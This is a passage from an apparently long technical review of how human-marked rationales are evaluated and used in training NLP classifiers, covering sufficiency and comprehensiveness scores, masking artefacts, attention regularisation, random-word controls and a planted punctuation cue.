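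Dropping a word from the rationale returns it to the rest of the text, so each drop affects both curves. Suppose someone marks "awful", "dull" and "dreadful" in a negative review. Without "dull", the rationale is still convincing, so sufficiency hardly changes. But the rest of the text now contains "dull", which may be enough for the model to predict "negative", so comprehensiveness falls quickly. The opposite happens with "blond" and "brown" in e-SNLI. Dropping "blond" makes the rationale insufficient, and returning it to the rest of the text has little effect without "brown".

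| Pattern | Sufficiency as words are dropped | Comprehensiveness as words are dropped | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Falls slowly | Falls fast | Several marked words each reveal the label |
| Dependency | Falls fast | Falls slowly | Marked words reveal the label only in combination |
| Irrelevance | Falls slowly | Falls slowly | Many marked words do nothing for the prediction |
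| Brevity | Falls fast | Falls fast | A few marked words each add evidence that the prediction needs |

Redundancy was clearest in the film reviews but also appeared in SST and WikiAttack. e-SNLI and MultiRC mostly showed dependency, which makes sense because a reader has to compare two sentences in e-SNLI and combine several in MultiRC. In FEVER, both curves fell fast. The paper's discussion calls this pattern irrelevance, but its own scheme classifies it as brevity, which fits the reasoning better.

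The evidence for dependency is slightly weaker in MultiRC than in e-SNLI because MultiRC rationales are whole sentences, and dropping words at random makes them ungrammatical. RoBERTa's confidence may fall partly because such text was rare in its training data. This problem affects all of these measures.

### Why shortened text distorts the scores

A model learns to classify complete texts, so when researchers delete or mask most of the words, they test it on a kind of input it was not trained on. Its confidence may then change because evidence is missing or because the text is unusual, and the sensitivity score cannot distinguish between these causes.

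Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a uniform colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with damaged photographs, since the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify many of them.

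With text, a model's confidence can even rise again as more words are removed. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took a film review containing the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" and replaced its words with a placeholder, in order of importance. The probability of a positive review fell from over 99% to 71.7% after they replaced "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". It then climbed as they replaced the remaining words, reaching 94.8% when only "words" was left.

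The direction of the distortion depends on which label a model tends to predict for broken text. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for any jumble of words, almost any rationale for a positive prediction will look sufficient, and none will look comprehensive. Rationales for its negative predictions will look insufficient but very comprehensive. Subtracting the model's output for an empty text removes only part of this bias, because that output may differ from its output for a scattering of words.

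Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe the problem more precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for any one trained model, removing words clearly caused the drop in confidence, because nothing else changed. But people expect the drop to reflect what the model has learned from its data, and on unfamiliar text it also depends on the random numbers the model started with and on its training settings. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary and a researcher then masks the word. The model has never seen the mask token in this task, so nothing in its training data determined how it should respond.

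The results also depend on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing random words from texts, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models per dataset. Blocking attention to the words, or replacing them with the mask token, reduced accuracy the least. Deleting words from SST snippets lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention to them did. Carton and colleagues used deletion with RoBERTa on the same kind of snippet, so some of the insufficiency they found in SST may have come from deletion itself.

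As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training on shortened texts. They add a copy of every example to each batch, keeping only a random 5% to 50% of its words and leaving the label unchanged. This reduced average accuracy on full texts by only 0.7 points and made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened ones. It also made it harder to find words that sent a model's confidence to one extreme or the other, which had been too easy with standard models. For each text, the researchers tried random subsets of words and kept the best one for each measure. On the SNLI sentence pairs, BERT lost no confidence on the best subsets after standard training, but lost about 15 points after training on shortened texts. On BoolQ, the highest comprehensiveness found by this search fell from 56 to 32 points.

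Scores obtained by retraining on shortened texts describe the new model and may not hold for the one already in use, an objection that *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) raises against retraining in general. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes removing part of each word's numerical representation, with the amount depending on the word's importance score. This suits attribution methods, which give graded scores. A human rationale usually contains only ones and zeros, so the procedure would keep marked words whole and erase the rest.

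Comparisons between models are especially risky. Crothers and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, where the models had nearly identical macro-F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. They masked words in order of importance until the predicted label changed. The label never changed for 9% of comments with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words is unlikely to make a harmless comment abusive, so RoBERTa's stability was arguably correct, but the measure penalizes it. Crothers and colleagues accept masking for comparing explanations of the same model, but not for comparing models. Hsia and colleagues even raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions on full texts, by making the model detect shortened texts and respond to them differently.

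Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tested Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that, before fine-tuning, they did little better than chance on e-SNLI and FEVER. Some predictions collapsed onto a single label. If a model gives the same answer whatever it reads, masking words cannot show which ones matter. The researchers suspect that low accuracy explains some of the inconclusive results in earlier studies.

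### Sufficiency as the impact of context

Carton and colleagues suggested that tests like theirs might predict which rationales would improve a model, but left the question open. Kamp and colleagues investigated it by comparing sufficiency with how well a model can learn to identify the rationale words and how much its labels improve with attention regularisation.

They used 14 versions of six datasets. SST, e-SNLI and HateXplain already had rationales in the usual format, with HateXplain in two versions that differ in how they merge the annotators' markings. AURC-8, the argument dataset, also came in two versions, one with familiar test topics and one with new ones. The remaining eight versions came from two older collections annotated for grammar and for names. For these, a model decides whether a sentence contains, say, an adverb phrase or the name of an organisation, and the phrase or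 name is the rationale. These rationales cover only 1% of the words in the grammar data and 7% in the name data.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo three times on each version. BERT and ModernBERT can attend to words on both sides of a given word, whereas Pythia and GPT-Neo can attend only to earlier ones.

Kamp and colleagues calculate sufficiency as p(x) − p(r), as DeYoung and colleagues do, but rename it contextual impact. It is positive when the unmarked words support the label, negative when they weaken it, and zero when they make no difference. For example, the model was more confident that one SST snippet was positive when it read only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it read the whole snippet. Averaged over each dataset, contextual impact was mostly positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT. Deleting and masking the unmarked words gave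 similar results, with a correlation across datasets of 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia. The choice between the two methods therefore seems to matter little, although both produce unfamiliar text.

Attention regularisation had uneven effects. In the table, a gain or loss is consistent if its whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of no change.

| Model | Average gain (out of 14 versions) | Consistent gain | Consistent loss |
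|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 56 comparisons, ten showed consistent gains and six showed consistent losses. Kamp and colleagues advise caution even with these, because three runs are very few for estimating an interval. The largest gain was ModernBERT's 22% on HateXplain, but its F1 started at only 0.499 and remained below the 0.660 that BERT achieved with labels alone. The researchers mostly kept default training settings, so some baselines could probably be improved without rationales.

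The result for new topics is more striking. The table lists each model's F1 on the argument data after training on labels alone and the relative change with attention regularisation.

| Model | Same topics: F1 | Change | New topics: F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.808 | +1% | 0.692 | +14% |
| Pythia | 0.741 | −7% | 0.712 | −7% |
| ModernBERT | 0.733 | +1% | 0.702 | −3% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.677 | −1% | 0.674 | −3% |

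For BERT, regularisation narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new topics from about 12 points to two or three. The confidence interval for the gain on new topics runs from 10% to 18%, so chance variation across the three runs is unlikely to explain it. The result is consistent with rationales discouraging a model from memorising the vocabulary of particular debates. But the other three models got worse on new topics with the same rationales and kind of loss. The benefit evidently depends on the combination of model and rationales, which a score for the rationales alone cannot capture.

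#### Does sufficiency predict the gains?

Kamp and colleagues expected rationales with low contextual impact to be the most useful. If the marked words carry nearly all the evidence, a model should recognise them easily and benefit from attending to them. For BERT, the rank correlation between contextual impact and the gain from regularisation was −0.49 across datasets, which is in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.33). With one version from each of the six datasets, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant. The other models showed weak correlations or none.

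Sufficiency was no better at predicting how well a model could identify rationale words. The correlation was 0.14 for BERT and −0.09 for Pythia. Kamp and colleagues measured this ability as the word classifier's F1 divided by that of a baseline that gives every word the more common label. This ratio is hard to compare between datasets because the baseline's score varies. On adverb phrases the baseline scored 0.974, so no classifier could improve on it by more than 3%, while on the argument data it scored under 0.5, and BERT improved on it by more than 40%. The researchers adjusted for this difference when they calculated the correlations, but still found no relationship.

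They then looked at individual texts and found the opposite pattern. For each model, they compared the task on which regularisation had helped most with the one on which it had helped least. For BERT, these were the argument data with new topics and the stricter version of HateXplain. On the argument data, the regularised model correctly labelled 95% of the texts in the top tenth for contextual impact, but 33% of those in the bottom tenth. On HateXplain, the figures were 69% and 54%. The gap between the top and bottom tenths was 75 points on the better task and 38 on the worse one for GPT-Neo, 9 and 4 for Pythia, and 1 and −7 for ModernBERT. An appendix to the paper matches these last three pairs of figures to different models, but the main text's matching, used here, agrees better with the reported correlations.

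Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency describes how the rationale and its context interact and is a poor guide to the value of the rationale itself. This seems right, but part of the pattern follows from the definition. They calculate contextual impact using the probability of the correct label, whereas Carton and colleagues use the predicted one. If contextual impact is 0.6, the correct label must have a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so the original model must have labelled it correctly. If it is −0.6, that probability can be at most 0.4, and with two labels the model must have been wrong. This would hold even for words chosen at random. The paper reports such thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5 for BERT on the argument data, and for the model trained on labels alone they follow from the arithmetic.

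In the version of HateXplain that keeps every word any annotator marked, rationales had lower contextual impact in all four models than in the version that keeps only the words everyone marked. The gains from regularisation were also mostly larger; for Pythia, the gain was 7% rather than 3%. Kamp and colleagues suggest that disputed words contain useful information. This is plausible, but longer rationales are closer to the full text, so they tend to have lower contextual impact whatever the extra words contribute.

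### Deciding whether to train on a set of rationales

No known level of sufficiency separates useful rationales from useless ones, and filtering clinical rationales by sufficiency made little difference to accuracy in Metzner and colleagues' experiments. This is to be expected, because sufficiency is usually measured on a model trained only on labels. If the rationales are highly sufficient for that model, it may already be using the marked words and have little left to learn from them. If they are insufficient, they may be poor rationales, or they may mark evidence that the model doesn't use, like the conflict between "sits" and "laying". A low score doesn't distinguish these two cases, and only the second is a reason to train on the rationales.

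Sufficiency-accuracy after retraining is more informative because it shows whether the marked words contain enough evidence for some model to predict the label. Users should first check whether the length or position of the marks reveals the label. Comparing normalised scores by class quickly finds cases like "no attack". The measure can still mislead after this check, since the SST rationales scored badly on it, yet Joshi and colleagues got their best results on unfamiliar film reviews from models trained on rationales from the same source.

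Fidelity curves are more useful for planning the annotation than for deciding whether to train on rationales. Where rationales are redundant, as in the film reviews, annotators can probably mark fewer phrases with little loss, which agrees with Zaidan and colleagues' simulation of less thorough annotators. Where the marked words depend on each other, as in e-SNLI, a partial marking may help very little.

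For small models, the direct test is often quick enough to make these predictions unnecessary. In Kamp and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning took three or four minutes on the argument data, four to six minutes on SST, and seven or eight hours on e-SNLI. Adding rationales did not increase these times. With a few hundred marked texts, a researcher could train the intended model several times with and without rationales in an afternoon, and test both versions on data from a new source.

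## What happens when words are dropped from a rationale, added or swapped?

A model that learns to select rationale words will miss some words that people marked and select some they didn't. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton and colleagues estimated how much each kind of mistake hurts performance by randomly corrupting human rationales and giving them to a trained BERT model.

The experiments mainly used MultiRC, where BERT judges 68% of the proposed answers correctly after reading the full passage. The same model gets 74% right, a figure called the sufficiency-accuracy of the rationales, when it reads only the question, the proposed answer and the human rationale. The improvement comes from removing distractions. In the passage about Susan's birthday party, an extractor trained without human rationales left out the number of friends she has, and its predictor wrongly rejected the proposed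 answer. The predictor accepted the answer when given the human rationale.

The 74% is a rough estimate of what BERT could achieve on new passages if an extractor chose exactly the words people choose.

### Missing words and extra words

Recall and precision describe an imperfect rationale. Recall is the share of the words people marked that the model still reads, and precision is the share of the words the model reads that people marked. The table shows what 20% damage does to a 50-word rationale, which is about the average length in MultiRC.

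| Damage | What the model reads | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 20% | 40 marked words | 80% | 100% |
| Add 20% | 50 marked and 10 unmarked words | 100% | 83% |
| Swap 20% | 40 marked and 10 unmarked words | 80% | 80% |

In general, dropping N% of a rationale's words lowers recall to (100 − N)%, and adding N% more words lowers precision to 100 / (100 + N). Carton and colleagues altered rationales by increasing amounts, as in a fidelity curve, but recorded accuracy instead of confidence.

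On MultiRC, the rationale kept its advantage over the full passage until about 40% of its words were dropped, leaving 30 of 50. Adding 50 unmarked words, which halves precision, reduced that advantage much less. Carton and colleagues conclude that leaving out evidence is significantly worse than including irrelevant words.

This conclusion is probably right, but the test favours it. Dropping every word leaves the model with no evidence, whereas adding every unmarked word only restores the full passage, on which BERT is 68% accurate. Randomly chosen extra words are also easy to ignore. A real extractor is more likely to add a sentence that resembles the question, like those that misled the extractors in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Random dropping is unrealistic too, because it spreads the missing words across all the sentences, while a real extractor may miss a whole sentence. The 60%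 recall needed here is therefore not a reliable threshold for real extractors.

On HateXplain, Kamp and colleagues likewise found that rationales with more words marked were mostly more useful. They infer that when a text has just one annotator, how freely that person marks words probably affects how useful the rationales are.

### Datasets with less to gain

Errors in rationales are much less tolerable on FEVER and e-SNLI, where even undamaged rationales give no overall advantage over full texts. On FEVER, BERT is 90.2% accurate on full texts and 89.4% on rationales alone. On e-SNLI, its accuracy falls from 89.7% to 73.9%.

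Carton and colleagues also looked separately at the rationales from which BERT predicts the correct label. Even these lose their accuracy advantage over the full text once about 10% of their words are dropped on FEVER, or 3% to 4% on e-SNLI. An e-SNLI rationale has six tokens on average, so 3% to 4% is about one missing token for every five rationales. Adding unmarked words does less harm. Accuracy stays above the full-text level on FEVER and levels off on e-SNLI.

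People leave out necessary evidence too. One FEVER claim states that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The text mentions an agreement between the companies to produce films together, but also says Legendary belongs to the Wanda Group. The human rationale omits the statement about the Wanda Group, and without it the claim is much harder to refute. Carton and colleagues' best model selected that statement but still predicted that the text supported the claim.

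### Rationales that lead to a wrong answer

Carton and colleagues group together the MultiRC rationales for which BERT gives the wrong answer when it reads the rationale alone, which are 26% of the total. With the full passage, BERT answers 27% of the cases in this group correctly. For that 27%, switching to the rationale turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Such cases make up about 7% of the dataset (27% of 26%). Since accuracy still rose by six points overall, switching to the rationale must have corrected about 13% of the answers. For the rest of the group, BERT was wrong with either input, so many of these may be difficult questions rather than bad rationales.

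Dropping words and adding words both raise accuracy in this group, but this doesn't show that the rationales were harmful. The group starts at zero accuracy, so it can't get worse, and with only two possible answers, any change of answer makes it correct. The remaining 74% of rationales start at 100% accuracy, so they can only get worse. They keep their advantage until about half of their words are gone.

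### Two estimates of a rationale's value

The tests so far used a BERT trained only on full texts. Such a model tends to underestimate rationales because it wasn't trained on isolated fragments. A model also trained on rationales may overestimate them because it can learn to exploit label leakage.

Carton and colleagues suggest that the potential benefit lies between the two estimates. Both estimates show a gain for MultiRC, so rationales look promising there. The potential benefit for FEVER is small. The range for e-SNLI is too wide to be useful, since the first model gets 73.9% on the rationales and the second nearly 100%. Even the lower estimate can be too high if the model's default answer to unfamiliar fragments happens to be right.

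Carton and colleagues repeated the tests with altered rationales on the models trained with rationales. On MultiRC and FEVER, dropping words still hurt accuracy more than adding them, but on e-SNLI accuracy fell faster when words were added. Label leakage could explain this difference. Annotators marked nothing in the premise of a neutral pair, so adding a word from the premise removes the clue that the pair is neutral, while dropping a word from the hypothesis leaves that clue intact.

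### Four changes to training

These results suggested that rationale supervision should emphasize recall more and avoid rationales that mislead the model. Carton and colleagues made four changes to the extractor-predictor model, in which one BERT selects words and another predicts the label from them.

**Heavier weight on marked words.** The usual rationale loss penalises a missed word and an unnecessary one equally. Carton and colleagues tried multiplying the penalty for words that annotators marked by 3 or 5. If the extractor gives a marked word a mask value of 0.2, the usual penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and a weight of 5 raises it to 8.05. Under this loss alone, the extractor should normally favour a word when annotators are more likely than not to mark it. A weight of 5 lowers that threshold to a one-in-six chance.

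The extractor averages its word scores across each sentence and keeps or drops the sentence as a unit. If the scores for "she has five friends" are 0.5, −1, 3 and 1.5, the average is 1, so the extractor favours keeping all four words, including "has". This suits MultiRC and FEVER, where the rationales consist of whole sentences, but not e-SNLI, where people marked single words. Coarse targets can also be a weakness in work on images, where annotators usually draw boxes or outlines. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) warns that training towards such regions may make explanations look better without improving the decisions.

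**Importance embeddings** mark each word as selected or rejected by the extractor, instead of hiding the rejected words. The model adds one learned vector to the representation of each selected word and another to that of each rejected word. The predictor can then recover evidence that the extractor missed. But it can also use words outside the rationale, so the rationale no longer shows for certain which words the prediction was based on.

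In **selective supervision**, the predictor first receives each human rationale alone during training. If it predicts the wrong label, the model learns from that example's label but not its rationale.

The table gives label accuracy in percent.

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on full texts, labels only | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Extractor and predictor, no human rationales | 67.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
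| Extractor and predictor, plain rationale supervision | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best model with the changes | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

Plain rationale supervision did worse than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets. The best model for each dataset beat ordinary BERT, although the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). All three of these models used importance embeddings. The MultiRC and FEVER models also used whole sentences, while the MultiRC model used a weight of 5 and the e-SNLI model a weight of 3.

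However, Carton and colleagues picked each best model from 72 candidates for MultiRC, 72 for FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, while plain supervision had only three settings to choose from. If the scores of 72 equally good models varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest would be about 1.2 points above the average. An effect of that size would account for most of the 1.3-point gain on FEVER, but less than half of the 3.1-point gain on MultiRC. The significance tests don't show whether selection explains the gains, because they compare two finished models and don't measure how the results would change if both were trained again.

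A regression over all the candidates is less affected by one lucky run. The table shows the estimated effect of each change in percentage points, with asterisks marking significant effects.

| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier weight on marked words | +1.7* | +0.7* | +0.5 |
| Whole sentences | +1.5* | +0.1 | Not used |
| Importance embeddings | +1.2* | +0.6* | −1.0* |
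| Selective supervision | +0.4 | −0.6* | −3.2* |

The results for heavier weights fit the idea that recall matters most. On MultiRC, the plain supervised extractor found 53% of the marked words, below the 60% from the damage test, and the best extractor found 78%, above it. But high recall is evidently not the only way to improve, since the best MultiRC model without heavier weights found only 47% of the marked words and still reached 70.8% accuracy.

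On e-SNLI, there may be no improvement to explain. The best model without importance embeddings scored 89.9%, 0.2 points below the overall best. Its recall was 100% and its precision 20%. An extractor would get those figures by keeping nearly every word, which would make the predictor little different from ordinary BERT.

Selective supervision made the extractor worse at reproducing both the useful rationales and the others, although it should have helped with the useful ones. On FEVER, for example, the F1 overlap with useful rationales fell from 79.0 to 61.2. Carton and colleagues suspect that discarding rationales left too little training data. The selection rule may also have contributed, because it discards good rationales whose evidence the model has not yet learned to use.

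### Noise in the training texts

Carton and colleagues measured accuracy only on in-domain data, where unmarked words can help for the wrong reasons. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested this by changing the training texts instead of the model's input at test time. They replaced a share of either the marked or the unmarked words with random words, trained models on the result, and tested them on intact texts from the same source and from new sources.

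Their prediction comes from a simple linear model. Suppose x₁ stands for the evidence and determines the label y, while x₂ is a spurious cue that accompanies x₁ because both depend on the same hidden factor. If every coefficient and variance in the model is 1 and x₁ carries additional noise with variance s, linear regression gives them the weights

β₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s) and β₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

Without noise, the regression gives the evidence a weight of 1 and the spurious cue a weight of 0. At s = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and at s = 3 both are one third. Noise in the evidence thus makes a model rely more on the spurious cue, which should harm it most on out-of-domain data. If the evidence is already imperfect, noise in the cue makes the model rely less on the cue, which should help on such data.

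For the film reviews in the table, the marked words are the ones people changed when they edited each review just enough to reverse its sentiment. For the sentence pairs, the marked words are the e-SNLI rationales. The figures are accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Test data | No noise | Half of marked words | All marked words | Half of unmarked words | All unmarked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
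| Support vector machine | Film reviews (in-domain) | 87.8 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| | Yelp | 79.9 | 71.4 | 51.5 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| BERT | Film reviews (in-domain) | 87.4 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 85.8 | 71.3 |
| | Yelp | 83.7 | 80.2 | 52.3 | 78.3 | 70.1 |
| BERT | SNLI (in-domain) | 91.6 | 86.2 | 71.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
| | MNLI, matched | 75.6 | 69.1 | 53.3 | 71.8 | 70.8 |

The support vector machine's results fit the prediction well. With noise in place of every marked word, it still classified 76.7% of film reviews correctly but did little better than guessing on Yelp. The unmarked words must therefore contain many cues that work for film reviews but not for restaurants. Replacing the unmarked words with noise lowered its accuracy on film reviews by almost 10 points but slightly improved its accuracy on Yelp. If the model had been tested only on film reviews, the two replacements would have looked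 about equally harmful.

BERT did not benefit in the same way from noise in the unmarked words. Replacing half of them lowered its accuracy on Yelp more than replacing half of the marked words did. Replacing only 10% to 30% of the unmarked words raised accuracy on Yelp from 83.7% to about 85%, but the starting figure may be too low. In another condition, replacing 10% of the words that an attention model had picked out raised BERT's in-domain accuracy from 87.4% to 93.0%, and there is no obvious reason for such a large gain.

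The same percentage of noise also replaces different numbers of marked and unmarked words. Film reviews contain far more unmarked words than marked ones. In the inference test the reverse was often true, because Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least 10 marked words. The larger losses from noise in the marked words in that test may partly reflect how many words were replaced. Keeping only those pairs also excluded every neutral pair, which left a choice between two labels.

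Their results on the 2007 film reviews are harder to dismiss in this way, because only about a tenth of the words are marked. Replacing that tenth lowered the accuracy of Longformer, a BERT-like model for long texts, from 88.6% to 62.2% on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it only to 84.7%. (The paper's main text reports this as a gain of 3.9 points, but its table shows a loss.) A support vector machine trained on the same reviews showed almost no difference between the two replacements, scoring 59.3% and 61.6% on Yelp.

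Kaushik and colleagues did not find the predicted pattern for words chosen by attention or gradients, and took this as a sign that human feedback adds something. In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) later ran a similar test on inference data with words chosen by a classifier's gradients. Masking those words lowered BERT's accuracy more than masking the others, on both in-domain and out-of-domain data. The chosen words overlapped only moderately with human rationales (F1 of 0.46). Damaging a set of words can therefore do more harm than damaging the rest even when people did not choose the set.

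People can also swap rationale words so that the correct label changes and the rest of the text stays the same. The word "horror" then appears in both a negative review and its edited positive version, so it no longer helps predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues compared models trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited in this way, with models trained on 3,400 original reviews. Including the edited reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon reviews and from 72.6% to 82.8% on tweets. The comparison does not account for the extra work of editing a review rather than labelling one.

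Wen and colleagues automated such edits by using a language model to replace the words their classifier had picked. Training with these edits raised BERT's average accuracy from 60.4% to 68.4% on inference data from new sources and tests designed to expose shortcuts. Human edits raised it to 65.4%, but people had edited only some of the 20,000 training pairs, so part of the difference may come from the larger number of automatic edits.

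## Would random words work as well as the words people marked?

Training with an explanation loss gives a model information about which words matter, but it also adds a second loss to reduce. The second loss might help even if the information were worthless, so a gain over a model trained on labels alone does not show that the rationales caused it.

The second loss could help by slowing overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training texts that do not recur in new ones. BERT has enough parameters to memorise the labels of a few hundred reviews one by one. Part of each training step now goes towards matching an attention target, which in effect adds noise and interferes with the memorising. In the imitation experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, random words had already given an older type of network about two-thirds of the benefit of attention-based explanations.

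In a random-word control, researchers train another model with the same loss and the same number of marked words in each text, but choose the words at random. If this model improves as much as the one trained on human rationales, the gain does not depend on which words people marked. Researchers can test written explanations in a similar way by shuffling them between examples.

### Random words in text classification

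Herrewijnen and colleagues ran this control with BERT and DeBERTa on film reviews, SST, HateXplain and VAST, a set of readers' comments that argue for or against a topic. They trained on 100, 200 or 500 texts and on the full sets, using the five losses described earlier and three runs per setting. They drew the random words from outside the human rationale whenever a text had enough unmarked words. Another baseline was meant to spread attention evenly over all words.

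The table gives BERT's F1 after training on film reviews. The figures for human and random words are averages over the five losses.

| Test data | Training reviews | Labels only | Even attention | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| | 200 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| | 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
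| Yelp | 100 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | 200 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| | 500 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 1,472 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With 200 or 500 training reviews, random words produced most of the gain that human rationales did, both in-domain and on Yelp. With the full training set, there was hardly any gain. Human rationales were usually a point or two ahead, but three runs and 189 film reviews in the test set are too few to establish a difference that small. Results also varied a great deal between individual losses. With 500 reviews, human rationales scored 0.92 in-domain and random words 0.80 under squared error, but under absolute error the scores were 0.81 and 0.92.

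SST gave similar results. After training on all 6,541 snippets, BERT averaged 0.91 with human rationales, 0.90 with random words and 0.89 with labels alone. For stance, the in-domain test has only 21 comments, so one comment can move the score by about 0.05. On tweets about presidential candidates, models trained on all the VAST comments averaged 0.50 with either kind of word and 0.49 with labels alone.

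Hate speech is a partial exception. BERT trained on the full HateXplain set scored one or two points higher with human rationales than with random words on each of three new sources. DeBERTa trained on 500 posts averaged 0.65 in-domain with human rationales, 0.51 with random words and 0.39 with labels alone. The random-word scores varied widely between runs, so some of those models may have failed to learn the task. When trained on all the posts, DeBERTa scored 0.73 with human rationales and 0.72 with random words.

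Some of the published figures are unusable. The table of BERT's in-domain results for HateXplain repeats the one for SST. In several DeBERTa tables, the rows for human and random words are identical, including the standard deviations, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce. Those rows should not count as evidence that random words work as well as human ones.

The film-review comparison has another weakness. Three of the five losses use the softmax target, which gives marked words little extra weight in long texts. For a review of average length, the human target and a random one agree on about 90% of the attention, so similar results are unsurprising. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because results were also close on SST, where the two targets agree on only 56% of the attention for an average snippet.

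### Does the second loss act as noise?

To test the noise explanation, Herrewijnen and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training texts. Nothing in a text then predicts its label, so a model can reduce its label loss on the training texts only by memorising them. BERT trained on labels alone began to overfit after about 100 steps, and DeBERTa after about 70. With an added explanation loss (squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa), the models did not converge during the experiment. Their loss curves looked much the same whether the explanation loss used words people had marked or random words.

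This is good evidence that the second loss slows memorising, whichever words it uses, but weaker evidence that slower memorising caused the gains on real labels. Shuffling the labels also removes any advantage human rationales might have, since a phrase that justifies "negative" doesn't help when the label is "positive".

Differences in training settings may also explain some of the gains. Herrewijnen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for the label-only model and for each loss. With 100 SST snippets, the label-only model's rate was 0.0000001, so low that the model could hardly have learned anything. The rate for attention mass was 400 times higher. That loss gave an F1 of 0.72 with human rationales and 0.73 with random words, compared with 0.55 for labels alone, but the label-only model might have achieved much of this gain with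 a better learning rate. The paper lists one rate per loss, so human and random words apparently shared it, which makes comparing them with each other fairer than comparing either with labels alone.

Training the model to spread its attention evenly did not help, although this also adds a second loss. Perhaps noise hinders memorising only if it differs from text to text. But this baseline may not have worked as intended. The published formula adds the entropy of the attention weights to the loss. Entropy is highest when attention is even, so reducing the loss would concentrate attention on fewer words. The multiplier that balances the two losses does not correct this.

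### A planted cue

Ordinary test sets may contain few cues that rationales could teach a model to ignore, so Herrewijnen and colleagues added one to a chosen share of a set of 500 film reviews. In the positive reviews they altered, they replaced full stops and question marks with "!", and in the negative ones they replaced full stops and exclamation marks with "?". They then tested the models on reviews with the same cue, on unaltered reviews, and on reviews with the cue flipped, so that positive ones contained question marks. The random words never included "!" or "?", so any advantage of human rationales over random words cannot come merely from directing attention away from the punctuation.

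BERT scored almost perfectly whenever the cue matched the label. When 75% of the training reviews contained the cue, the label-only model scored only 0.55 on unaltered reviews. BERT scored about the same (0.57) after training on 100 ordinary reviews, so the label-only model had apparently learned little about sentiment from the altered ones. It got every flipped review wrong, for an F1 of zero. When 25% of the training reviews were altered, its F1 on flipped reviews was 0.07.

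The table shows BERT's F1 with each loss.

| Loss | Unaltered reviews, 75% of training altered: human | Random | Flipped reviews, 25% of training altered: human | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Attention mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Order loss | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

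On unaltered reviews, human rationales clearly beat random words with three of the losses and slightly beat them with attention mass. The exception was order loss, which raised F1 substantially with either kind of word. With that loss, random words did better than human rationales (0.85 against 0.75) when half the training reviews were altered.

Flipped reviews were a much harder test. Human rationales never raised BERT's F1 above 0.07 when half of the training reviews contained the cue, or above 0.01 when 75% did. BERT had learned to judge the wording of a review when the punctuation gave no signal, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted. A larger λ helped on flipped reviews when the target was a human rationale. A λ tuned on ordinary accuracy may therefore be too low when the goal is to make a model ignore a cue, as Ross and colleagues warned.

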